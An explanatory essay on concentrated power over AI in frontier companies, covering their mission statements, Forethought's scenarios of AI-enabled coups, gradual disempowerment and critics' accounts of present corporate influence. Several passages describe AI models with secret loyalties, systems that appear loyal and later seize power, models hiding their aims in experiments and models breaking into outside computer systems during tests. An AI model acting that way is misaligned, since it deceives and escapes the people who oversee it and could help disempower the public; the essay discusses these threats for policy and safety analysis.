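# Risks of concentrated power over AI in companies that claim a civilisational mission

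## The argument, the companies and their stated missions

Frontier companies are the few that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok and which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over in February 2026. Palantir is often discussed alongside them, but it sells software that armies, intelligence agencies and large firms use to apply AI to their own data. Training and running frontier models takes more compute, meaning chips and data centres, than most organisations can afford.

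These companies also claim a civilisational mission, meaning that they aim to serve humanity, democracy or the West as well as their customers and owners. Critics object to companies holding unusual private power while claiming to act for everybody. Some of the companies' leaders share part of this worry. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), described two possible futures. In one, "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and hold power through it. In the other, which he prefers, people hold that power in a decentralised way.

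The argument behind the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI is a source of power.
2. A few companies control it.
3. Those companies answer only weakly to the people whom their decisions affect.
4. Therefore a few people could shape outcomes for whole nations and for civilisation.

Evidence can count against each premise. Whether AI confers power depends on what it lets its owner do to others. The part easiest to test by experiment is whether a company can steer the public through its models and its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and accounts on someone's behalf). Whether a few companies control AI depends on whether control is narrowing or spreading. Weak accountability is harder to assess, because a company might answer to its own charter, to a government or to a regulator. It therefore has to be split into separate questions about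 whether charters, trusts and pledges restrain the leaders, who prevails when a company and a government disagree, and whether the companies write the rules that bind them.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If thousands of firms could build a frontier model, the power would still exist, but no small group would hold it. If one firm built every such model but a legislature could overrule it on any point, the firm would be more like the operator of an electricity grid. The argument does not assume that anyone has bad intentions, since the conclusion is about what a few people could do.

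The step from "a few companies" to "a few people" needs support, and the companies' share structures provide some. Fortune (2026), citing SpaceX's prospectus, reported that Musk held 85% of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register shares for sale to the public, the company's seven co-founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, although a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board.

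### Kinds of power and ways of holding it

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. The sociologist Michael Mann sorted the sources of power into economic, military, political and ideological, and AI could add to any of them.

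Economic power comes from controlling what others need. If governments and industries came to depend on one company's models or data centres, that company could dictate terms to them. Military power is organised force. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and an army could use the same skill against an enemy's networks. Political power is control over the machinery of the state. Stead and Hobbs describe how someone with privileged access to the AI systems inside government offices and law enforcement could use them to overwhelm the checks that normally limit an abuse of office. Ideological power is influence over what people know and believe. A company would exercise it by tuning a popular chatbot to favour one side of a public dispute.

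Having one kind of power often helps a company gain another, but doesn't guarantee it. A rich company can pay for lobbyists and political advertising and still have no soldiers and little influence over public opinion. Revenue is therefore weak evidence of the other kinds of power, and the first premise needs separate support for each.

What a company controls also matters. Control of a model lets a company decide what the model will do, what it will refuse and who may use it, while control of a platform gives it a channel through which people encounter information and AI. SpaceX owns both the Grok model and the social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes X as "a foundational distribution and data engine" for AI, meaning that X helps to supply Grok with data and put it in front of users.

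Companies with influence over standards help shape the tests and rules that every developer has to meet. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. Industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Axios noted that the body's voluntary reviews could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. A company with a strong voice in such a body would have some influence over its rivals' models.

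The distinction is useful when people propose open-weight models as a solution to concentrated power. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it, and no company can restrict or recall the copies afterwards. This weakens the developer's influence over the model, but it doesn't change who owns the platforms or who sits on the standards body, and anyone who wants to run the model at scale still needs the compute.

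### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions. First, AI enables one actor, or a small group, to acquire power. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Under these conditions, a very small group makes the decisions that matter and most people have lost any effective say.

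Ordinary market dominance can do harm, for example through overcharging, without depriving most people of a say in how their society runs. Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. That is a reason to watch the company and perhaps to regulate it, but its customers can still vote, sue, complain to a competition authority or design a rival chip.

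Entrenchment separates the two most clearly, and Stead and Hobbs explain why AI might bring it about. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. Workers and soldiers have had leverage because others needed their labour. Rival states and firms have caught up with those ahead, and individual leaders have died. If AI systems did the work, followed one person's orders, kept their owner permanently ahead and carried that owner's values forward, each of these routes to change would narrow, which does not follow from a large market share alone.

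Stead and Hobbs argue that power could also become concentrated if a developer makes its AI available to nearly everyone but captures almost all the economic gain and so reaches a position that nobody can challenge. Wide access to a product therefore does not necessarily prevent concentration. Their definition also uses words of degree, such as "severely" and "sufficient", without setting a threshold, so two careful observers could disagree about how close the same company is to meeting it.

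Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, together with any realistic way to restore it. People might still be alive and even prosperous. This loss would fall on humanity as a whole, whereas in Stead and Hobbs's scenario a few people keep their influence and the majority lose theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to take the decisions back, and that each step from delegation to permanent loss needs its own evidence. The same caution applies to Stead and Hobbs's scenario.

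### The stated missions

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its current documents word the mission consistently but define AGI differently. The Charter of OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while OpenAI's *About* describes it as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the company's tax filings year by year and found that the 2024 filing cut the mission statement from several sentences to one and dropped its mention of safety. Gioino (2026), reporting for Fortune, connected the cut with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business and with concern that safety would lose priority. The Charter still has a section on long-term safety, however.

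Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose has also changed, though less. The company's first certificate of incorporation, from 2021, referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", as Willison (2026) found in documents from the state of Delaware.

SpaceXAI now shares the mission of its parent, which aims to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", according to the prospectus quoted by Fortune. SpaceX says Grok is meant to advance humanity's understanding of the universe through "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promises "personal superintelligence" and presents its wide availability as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Google DeepMind says its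 mission is to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity.

Unlike the other five companies, which say their missions are to benefit everyone, Palantir has told investors that its mission is to support Western liberal democracy and its allies, a group of states with enemies.

The companies' mission statements fit that sorting, but their conduct fits it less clearly. SpaceX sells a version of Grok to governments and runs a satellite network, Starshield, for national security customers. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rallied companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China to build powerful models. A company that believes American leadership is good for humanity can cite its mission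 to benefit humanity as a reason to promote American leadership.

Whether a company serves a nation or humanity still matters. A nation's government can tell a company what it wants and withdraw its contracts, but humanity has no representative who can do the same. A company that serves humanity can therefore more easily refuse a government in humanity's name, and more easily decide for itself what humanity needs.

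### Restraint or licence

A mission could restrain a company. In its Charter, OpenAI makes promises that an ordinary business would not make. It says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and it commits to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". If another project that shares its values and its concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter suggests that this could apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

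Company law can give a stated mission some legal weight. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm, which a nonprofit foundation governs, are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This legal form gives directors a ground for turning down profit but does not specify how much they should turn down.

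The same missions can justify actions that an ordinary company would struggle to defend. OpenAI's Charter also holds that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders similarly reasoned that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and sales. Once a company accepts that premise, building the next data centre and releasing the next model count as serving the mission, and slowing down looks like a failure of duty.

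Altman writes that OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue, and openly attributes them to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the two futures he describes leave out a field of many competing providers. If decentralisation means that everyone has access to AGI, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still claim to be spreading power. The criticism is fair, although Altman also wants democratic processes, not the laboratories alone, to settle the key decisions about AI. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its mission of reaching the stars includes no date by which such spending has to pay off.

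A mission's effect depends heavily on who interprets it. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the company's mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and, in the same passage, values it for letting staff act swiftly together instead of being distracted by competing goals. An employee could invoke that line to stop a harmful product, but so could an executive who wanted to override a colleague's doubts.

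The 318-page prospectus for Anthropic's share offering uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but it also warns investors that the company "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose. Such disclaimers are common in prospectuses, so the warning alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely and often criticises them, thinks that Anthropic wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says that pressure to deliver profits after the sale will test the company's commitment to humanity.

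The two readings imply different conduct. If a mission restrains a company, its leaders should sometimes have given up money, speed or control that they could lawfully have kept, and be able to cite the mission as the reason. If it works mainly as a licence, they should invoke it mostly to defend expansion, and loosen its wording as it becomes harder to keep to. OpenAI's shortened statement fits the licence reading, but a change in wording does not show a change in behaviour, and a company could well behave in both ways.

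## The view that company leaders could use AI to take or accumulate extreme power

A chief executive who ignores the company's mission still needs staff to carry out the decision, just as a president who ignores the constitution needs soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by doing the work of everyone who might have refused. It describes the danger of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power using AI in place of the human supporters earlier plotters needed.

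Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on their careers. It also covers slower routes to power, through wealth instead of force. Because she worked on both pieces, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had raised a similar worry earlier. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) wrote that a few people in control of superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history, which would contradict the principle of democracy. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) listed the concentration of power as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk, along with chaos caused by weak actors and the loss of control over AI.

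This argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of April 2025, so the argument is a forecast of what AI would make possible, not a claim that any present leader is planning a coup.

### Why plotters have needed other people

Large undertakings have needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. A leader who depends on that many people has to persuade them that the plan is at least acceptable. Dictators face the same constraint because they depend on soldiers, officials and workers.

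Some coups have nevertheless involved very few people. Forethought, citing Erica De Bruin's book on preventing coups, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can win if the rest of the army stands aside because it fears bloodshed, is confused or believes the coup has already succeeded. Forethought says mature democracies rarely see coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well.

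Someone planning a coup needs a few people to carry it out and many more not to intervene. AI soldiers could replace the people who carry it out. Those who might intervene are harder to deal with, although they would matter less in an army made up mostly of machines. After the coup, the new ruler could keep replacing people with AI until even the allies who had helped could be discarded.

### AI workforces that obey one leader

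An AI workforce consists of many copies of AI systems doing work that would otherwise need human staff. Forethought fears that armies, governments and AI companies will adopt AI workforces that obey any order from the person at the top.

Forethought doesn't expect this to happen automatically, because courts, legislators and the press will push for systems that obey the law. But leaders may insist on obedient AI for the same ordinary reasons they want obedient staff, such as getting a programme carried out quickly, without intending to seize power. Lawful behaviour is also hard to specify. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about which orders are legal. If a government buys military robots that must obey both the law and the president, and nobody has decided which comes first, the robots might follow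 an illegal order. A war or a pandemic would leave less time to decide.

Obedient AI could also do damage in government offices. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against political opponents and watch far more people than any human agency could. Civil servants can delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist about it. A leader who had replaced them with obedient AI, especially in a body such as an electoral commission, would no longer face that resistance.

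This danger comes more from heads of state than from company leaders, because a head of state already has authority over soldiers and officials. A chief executive has comparable authority only inside the company. Employees can check that authority only while the company needs their work, and a company that automates its own research needs them less. Forethought describes a scenario in which managers reject ethical limits on an AI engineer because they would hurt productivity. The system then carries out any legal instruction, including some that could later help someone take power.

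### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if its makers have given it a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Secret loyalties are the danger that most directly involves company leaders, because armed forces and ministries may buy AI from their companies. Forethought considers leaders within AI projects a greater risk in this respect than government officials or foreign adversaries.

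Military AI with a secret loyalty to somebody outside the chain of command would be harder to oppose than AI that openly obeyed a president. If a president demands that military AI put presidential orders above the law, opponents can object before anyone deploys it, and a court might stop it. They would not know to object to a secret loyalty. The AI would carry out generals' orders until those orders conflicted with the wishes of the person it secretly served.

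Researchers have shown in experiments that AI can hide its aims. In 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without others noticing. 80,000 Hours adds that detection methods will also improve, so hidden loyalties may prove easy to find. Its main doubts are that a company may refuse auditors the access they need, or that the company's AI may be too far ahead of theirs for them to understand what they are looking at. A legislature could require access, but a gap in capability is harder to fix by law, and the problem gets worse the further one company leads.

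### Exclusive access to decisive capabilities

If everyone had equally good AI, a small group would struggle to take over a country, because others could use their own AI to resist. Forethought expects fewer developers to have the best AI, and fewer people within each developer to have access to it. Rising costs would drive some developers out, automated research could put one far ahead, and a government might merge several into a single national project. Access within each developer would narrow as models became more dangerous, though executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions by citing their productivity, and officials by citing national security. Once AI did the research, few human researchers would need the newest models.

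The person left with access might command an enormous staff of AI workers. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of them around the clock, if AI by then uses computation as efficiently as the human brain does. This estimate is rough, with a thousandfold range. The AI workers could work on weapons or break into military systems. They could also do ordinary political work on an unusual scale, such as finding legal loopholes, planning election campaigns and choosing allies.

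Measures that protect the public from dangerous AI can add to this problem. Bengio pointed out that if governments license only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories may gain too much power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentration has advantages, because a sole developer would have no competitor tempting it to neglect safety, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. But competition to become that sole developer might lead companies and governments to take greater risks.

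Bengio proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, which governments would largely fund but not run. The laboratories would develop AI to defend humanity against dangerous AI, share their progress with one another and accept a ban on using AI for military or economic dominance. If one member country lost its democracy, the others would have comparable systems. He distrusted private investors, who would want market share, and single governments, which might want to use AI for military advantage or against domestic opponents. He also thought unchecked rulers make worse decisions about AI, because they settle on one interpretation of events while democracies weigh several. But the laboratories would keep much of their research confidential, so the public would have to rely heavily on whoever supervised them.

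The three dangers can reinforce one another. In a fictional example from Forethought, the US government merges frontier AI development into one project in 2030 and gives its director broad authority. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him and arranges for later systems to serve him secretly. The armed forces adopt those systems because no outside organisation is advanced enough to check them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. A company founder could do the same, but in this story the government created the monopoly that the director exploits.

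Forethought proposes several protections. Developers would add rules against assisting coups to the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several developers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators, auditors and other trusted outsiders would get the same access to powerful models as executives and heads of state. Forethought concedes that a leader set on taking power might remove some of these protections. It still expects them to help, partly because many people would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, and partly because most powerful people would lose if someone else succeeded.

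### Power without a coup

A company might also gain extreme power without seizing it, if governments came to depend on AI companies for tax revenue. Governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, and that governments would then mostly serve the companies' interests. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by natural resources to become less accountable to their citizens.

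Elections could continue while company leaders accumulated power, but would matter less if the economy changed so quickly that most big decisions were made between elections, if lobbying grew with the companies' wealth, or if voters relied on the companies' own models for political advice.

80,000 Hours illustrates the process with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government fears China and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the compute for American AI. The council, whose AI all runs on Apex's technology, produces economic models that predict economic collapse and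 a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could use their position to take control of the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most proposals and evaluate the options.

The scenario is deliberately stylised, and its government makes some avoidable mistakes. The most serious is letting a company with a third of the council's seats supply the advice the whole council relies on. A council with advisers from several developers, or with its own economists, might have blocked the merger. Still, the scenario shows how a company could gain control through purchasing decisions and committee seats, none of which would look like a seizure of power at the time.

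Hadshar also considers whether a company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a monopoly on AI that replaced this labour could collect a large part of it. But to outgrow the rest of the world, the company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading and avoid splitting into factions. No company is close to that share of output. Walmart, which had the largest revenue when Hadshar wrote, took in about $680 billion a year, equal to 0.6% of the world output of $110 trillion. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because output counts only the value that each business adds. The more plausible economic danger is that governments will have less reason to serve voters, because this doesn't require any company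 to become larger than a country.

### Disempowerment that nobody intends

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. They say economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. An economy that failed to provide what people wanted would have lost its customers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and the share that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

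AI could first remove the need for workers. Once it can do work better or more cheaply than people, every firm has a reason to replace them, and firms that refuse lose business to competitors that automate. Workers then have less to spend, so they also matter less as customers. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further automation. In a milder version, people stay rich through welfare payments or investments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In a harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities.

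Much of this matches the economic route in the 80,000 Hours profile, including the government that depends on taxes from AI profits. But Kulveit and colleagues allow for a future in which no humans keep control, not even the owners of AI companies, while 80,000 Hours considers only futures in which a few people do. Hadshar notes that the same process might stop partway, leaving most people powerless and a small group still in charge.

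Good intentions therefore offer little protection. A chief executive could sincerely keep every promise in the company's charter and still contribute to the result by selling a good product to willing customers. Protections against coups wouldn't help much either, because an audit that might catch a secret loyalty would find nothing wrong when thousands of firms each decide to cut costs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

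Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds feedback that makes each problem worse but none that restrains it, although people have often organised against technologies or redirected them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, and expect resistance to be difficult because AI erodes the power people would use to resist, such as their votes and economic weight. That reply is weaker early in the process, while most people still have jobs, votes and money.

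Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but he still expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks. He also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Expectations could trigger power grabs too. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. This is one reason its profile advises most readers to keep the risk in mind instead of campaigning against it.

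### How a short lead could become a long one

Exclusive access would be most dangerous if one developer moved far ahead of the rest. In a slide presentation, Bengio suggested that if AI speeds up AI research, one company and one country could come to dominate the world, starting with its economy.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts to speed up its research tenfold. The rival needs three months to reach the same point, and in that time the company makes as much progress as it would once have made in 30 months:

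3 months of lead × 10 times the old speed = 30 months of progress at the old pace

If the rival's research then speeds up tenfold too, the rival is still only three months behind, but the gap between the two companies' models equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, but Davidson takes a similar one seriously. Forethought cites his estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, which would be nine times the old speed. Three years is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2, an early and limited language model, and ChatGPT. Other researchers were more doubtful in a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, where the median respondent saw a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of AI matching humans at every task.

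How far ahead a lead puts a company depends heavily on how much research speeds up. If research runs at one and a half times the old pace, a three-month lead equals four and a half months of progress at the old pace. If it runs at twice the old pace, the same lead equals six months. In 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research. If that holds for other companies, a three-month lead currently amounts to less than six months of progress at the old pace. Such a lead could win customers, but it is hard to see how it would let a company overpower a government.

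Anthropic was judging its own work, and the finding covers a period in which people still direct the research, while Davidson's estimate is about what would happen after AI had replaced them. The present figure therefore can't rule out a much larger speed-up later, but the observed pace doesn't yet show one, so anyone who expects it has to argue from what full automation would change. The multiplication also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that the leader never has to wait for more chips or slow experiments. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the final gap would be smaller.

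### Rivals, armies, slow adoption and mistrust

Several companies with similar models could keep one another in check, and matching an existing model gets easier with time. Forethought reports that the cost of developing frontier models grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the compute needed to reach any given level of capability falls to about a third of what it was the year before. Less wealthy groups can therefore often match a frontier model one or two years later. That delay may be tolerable if research continues at about its present speed, but it would be far too long if research became ten times faster.

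Forethought agrees that competition lowers the risk, because developers could use their own AI systems to monitor their rivals' systems in important settings. It still sees a serious danger when there are several companies, because a head of state could demand obedience from AI supplied by any of them. Competition therefore offers less protection against a head of state seeking power than against a chief executive doing so.

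States also control the armed forces, and no chief executive can order an army to move. Of Forethought's four routes to a military coup, three depend on armed forces having already deployed fully autonomous systems. The fourth is to build a private force quickly and in secret, which would need weapons factories that a government could look for and inspect. Forethought replies that fear of falling behind a rival power could push armies to automate quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030. But fielding one such system is far short of automating enough of an army to stage a coup. The objection holds for now, and whether it continues to hold depends largely on what governments buy and whom they allow to command it.

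AI may also spread too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change more slowly than inventions appear. They expect organisations to be especially cautious about adopting AI where mistakes could be dangerous. If they are right, armies and ministries will keep their human staff for a long time, and there will be few institutions through which obedient AI workforces or AIs with secret loyalties could act. Gradual disempowerment would also slow down, leaving more time for the opposition that Jedlička expects.

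Slow adoption is a weaker objection to concerns about exclusive access, because a company can use its best models internally without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. But even a company with a large advantage in software would face many of the same delays as everyone else when it tried to act outside its own computers. Somebody would still have to build any weapon it designed, and even a brilliant political strategy would have to work on voters, judges and officials.

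Finally, coup plotters would have to trust an army of AI systems to stay obedient after it had won, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into outside computer systems during tests. 80,000 Hours accepts that fear of disobedient AI could deter some people. Forethought replies that the fear helps only if people can see the problem. Systems that merely appeared loyal might help a plotter take power and later take it for themselves, so a reckless or overconfident person could still try. Better methods of control would reassure careful plotters as well as everyone else. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that even if people knew how to control superintelligence, they would still need political institutions to stop some humans from using it against others.

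## The view that the companies already hold unaccountable power and that the mission protects it

Other critics think AI companies already have too much power, whether or not anyone ever builds superhuman AI. The AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies AI's effects on society, makes this case most broadly in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that AI has strengthened a few large technology companies, and would have done so even if the technology worked badly. The institute is impatient with debates about hypothetical worlds or whether ChatGPT is useful, and asks instead whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society.

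Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, argues in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that such companies are modern empires. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) expect that, years or decades from now, AI will weaken the exchange between politicians and voters, concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and deprive sources of reliable news of the resources they need. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they treat AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on human choices, so their argument doesn't rely on a forecast of superhuman AI. It does rely on a forecast about politics, which makes it weaker evidence of the power that companies hold today.

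### How dependence becomes influence

The dependence starts with compute, because developers of large models need more of it than most of them can own, so they rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the same report, describes one such deal, in which Microsoft gave OpenAI cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost and OpenAI promised to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and hand over part of its future revenue. The companies later loosened these terms, but in early 2025 Microsoft still had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had some leverage too, because its board could invoke a clause that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

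Smaller cloud companies can be in a weaker position. CoreWeave entered the market to address the shortage of compute, but its financial documents showed that it was heavily in debt and relied almost entirely on large technology companies, such as Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete.

A company that depends on a supplier has reasons to please it without being told to. After a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, said he would want to buy it. According to the AI Now Institute, he then made conciliatory remarks to avoid aggravating Google, on which he depended. The example relies on AI Now's reading of his motives, but it shows how influence could work without a threat or an order.

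Researchers face similar pressure. Hao told Kuo (2025), in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, that over the past decade AI researchers have increasingly been affiliated with companies instead of universities, so the public's understanding of AI comes largely through the companies that sell it. In a column for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa point out that those who stay at universities increasingly need private companies' permission to use frontier models, advanced compute and important datasets. A professor who hopes to keep that access might avoid a project that would embarrass the provider.

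News publishers depend on the same companies to bring them readers. Chegg, an education company, has sued Google under competition law, alleging that Google's AI summaries at the top of search results have reduced visits to Chegg's site. Jackson and Woolley fear that a few technology executives will gain more control over public debate as publishers weaken. Unlike a social network, which mostly passes on what other people have written, a chatbot composes its own answers under instructions from its maker that the reader can't see.

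Governments depend on private systems too. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) recounts in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that a senior Palantir executive said in 2021 that the company wanted to become "the US government's central operating system". An agency that has rebuilt its work around one company's software will find it expensive to leave, which gives the company leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. Veitch also cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, on why outsiders struggle to oversee these arrangements. Governments that use surveillance tools on their own citizens are reluctant to publish how the tools work, and laws on trade secrets and criminal investigations help keep the details private.

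The sums are still modest in the largest government market. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that several AI-related defence companies took a relatively small fraction of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion. Spending is an imperfect measure of dependence, because an army could pay little for a program it cannot work without. But the critics' clearest examples of influence concern businesses. It is harder to show that a public body changed a decision because it depended on an AI company, partly because such influence leaves no written order.

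### The mission as a shield

Hao compares AI companies to empires on five grounds. They take resources that are not theirs, such as the personal data of people who never agreed to its use in AI. They rely on very poorly paid labour, including contractors who moderate disturbing content. They control what the public knows about their technology. They justify their growth by pointing to a rival they portray as wicked, and they claim a civilising mission to bring progress to everyone.

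In her account, the rival and the mission support each other. She told Long Lead, a journalism studio, that OpenAI's enemy was originally Google and has increasingly become China, while the promise of progress for all humanity has stayed the same. In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she recalls that the British, Dutch and French empires each claimed to be better than the others and used that claim to justify plunder.

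Hao also told Democracy Now! that Altman could not match Google's money or its head start in hiring, so he needed another way to attract researchers and public goodwill, and found it in a nonprofit with an inspiring purpose. This is an interpretation of his motives, and Altman could have seen the advantage and still believed in the purpose. The mission could have helped OpenAI grow in either case.

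The more serious charge is that mission language keeps regulators away. Hao's main example is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023 to support research and influence policy on AI safety. The Forum warned that future models might help people make biological or chemical weapons, or escape human control. Hao says these warnings drew policymakers' attention in Washington away from the harm existing models were doing to copyright holders, workers and the environment.

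In 2025 she called the idea of models subverting human control completely theoretical. That description is now harder to defend, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside computer systems during tests. She could still be right about attention, since focusing on one real danger can lead people to neglect others. Jackson and Woolley think policymakers can address both immediate and longer-term dangers.

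The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that since the mid-2010s the technology industry has used competition with China to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a set of competition reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Anyone who asks for oversight can be accused of harming the national interest. The rivalry has since also become an argument for public subsidies and direct investment. OpenAI has argued that national security requires copyright law to let AI developers train on other people's work. AI Now concludes that the companies are becoming "too strategically important, to fail", meaning that a government afraid of losing to China might rescue them or hesitate to punish them.

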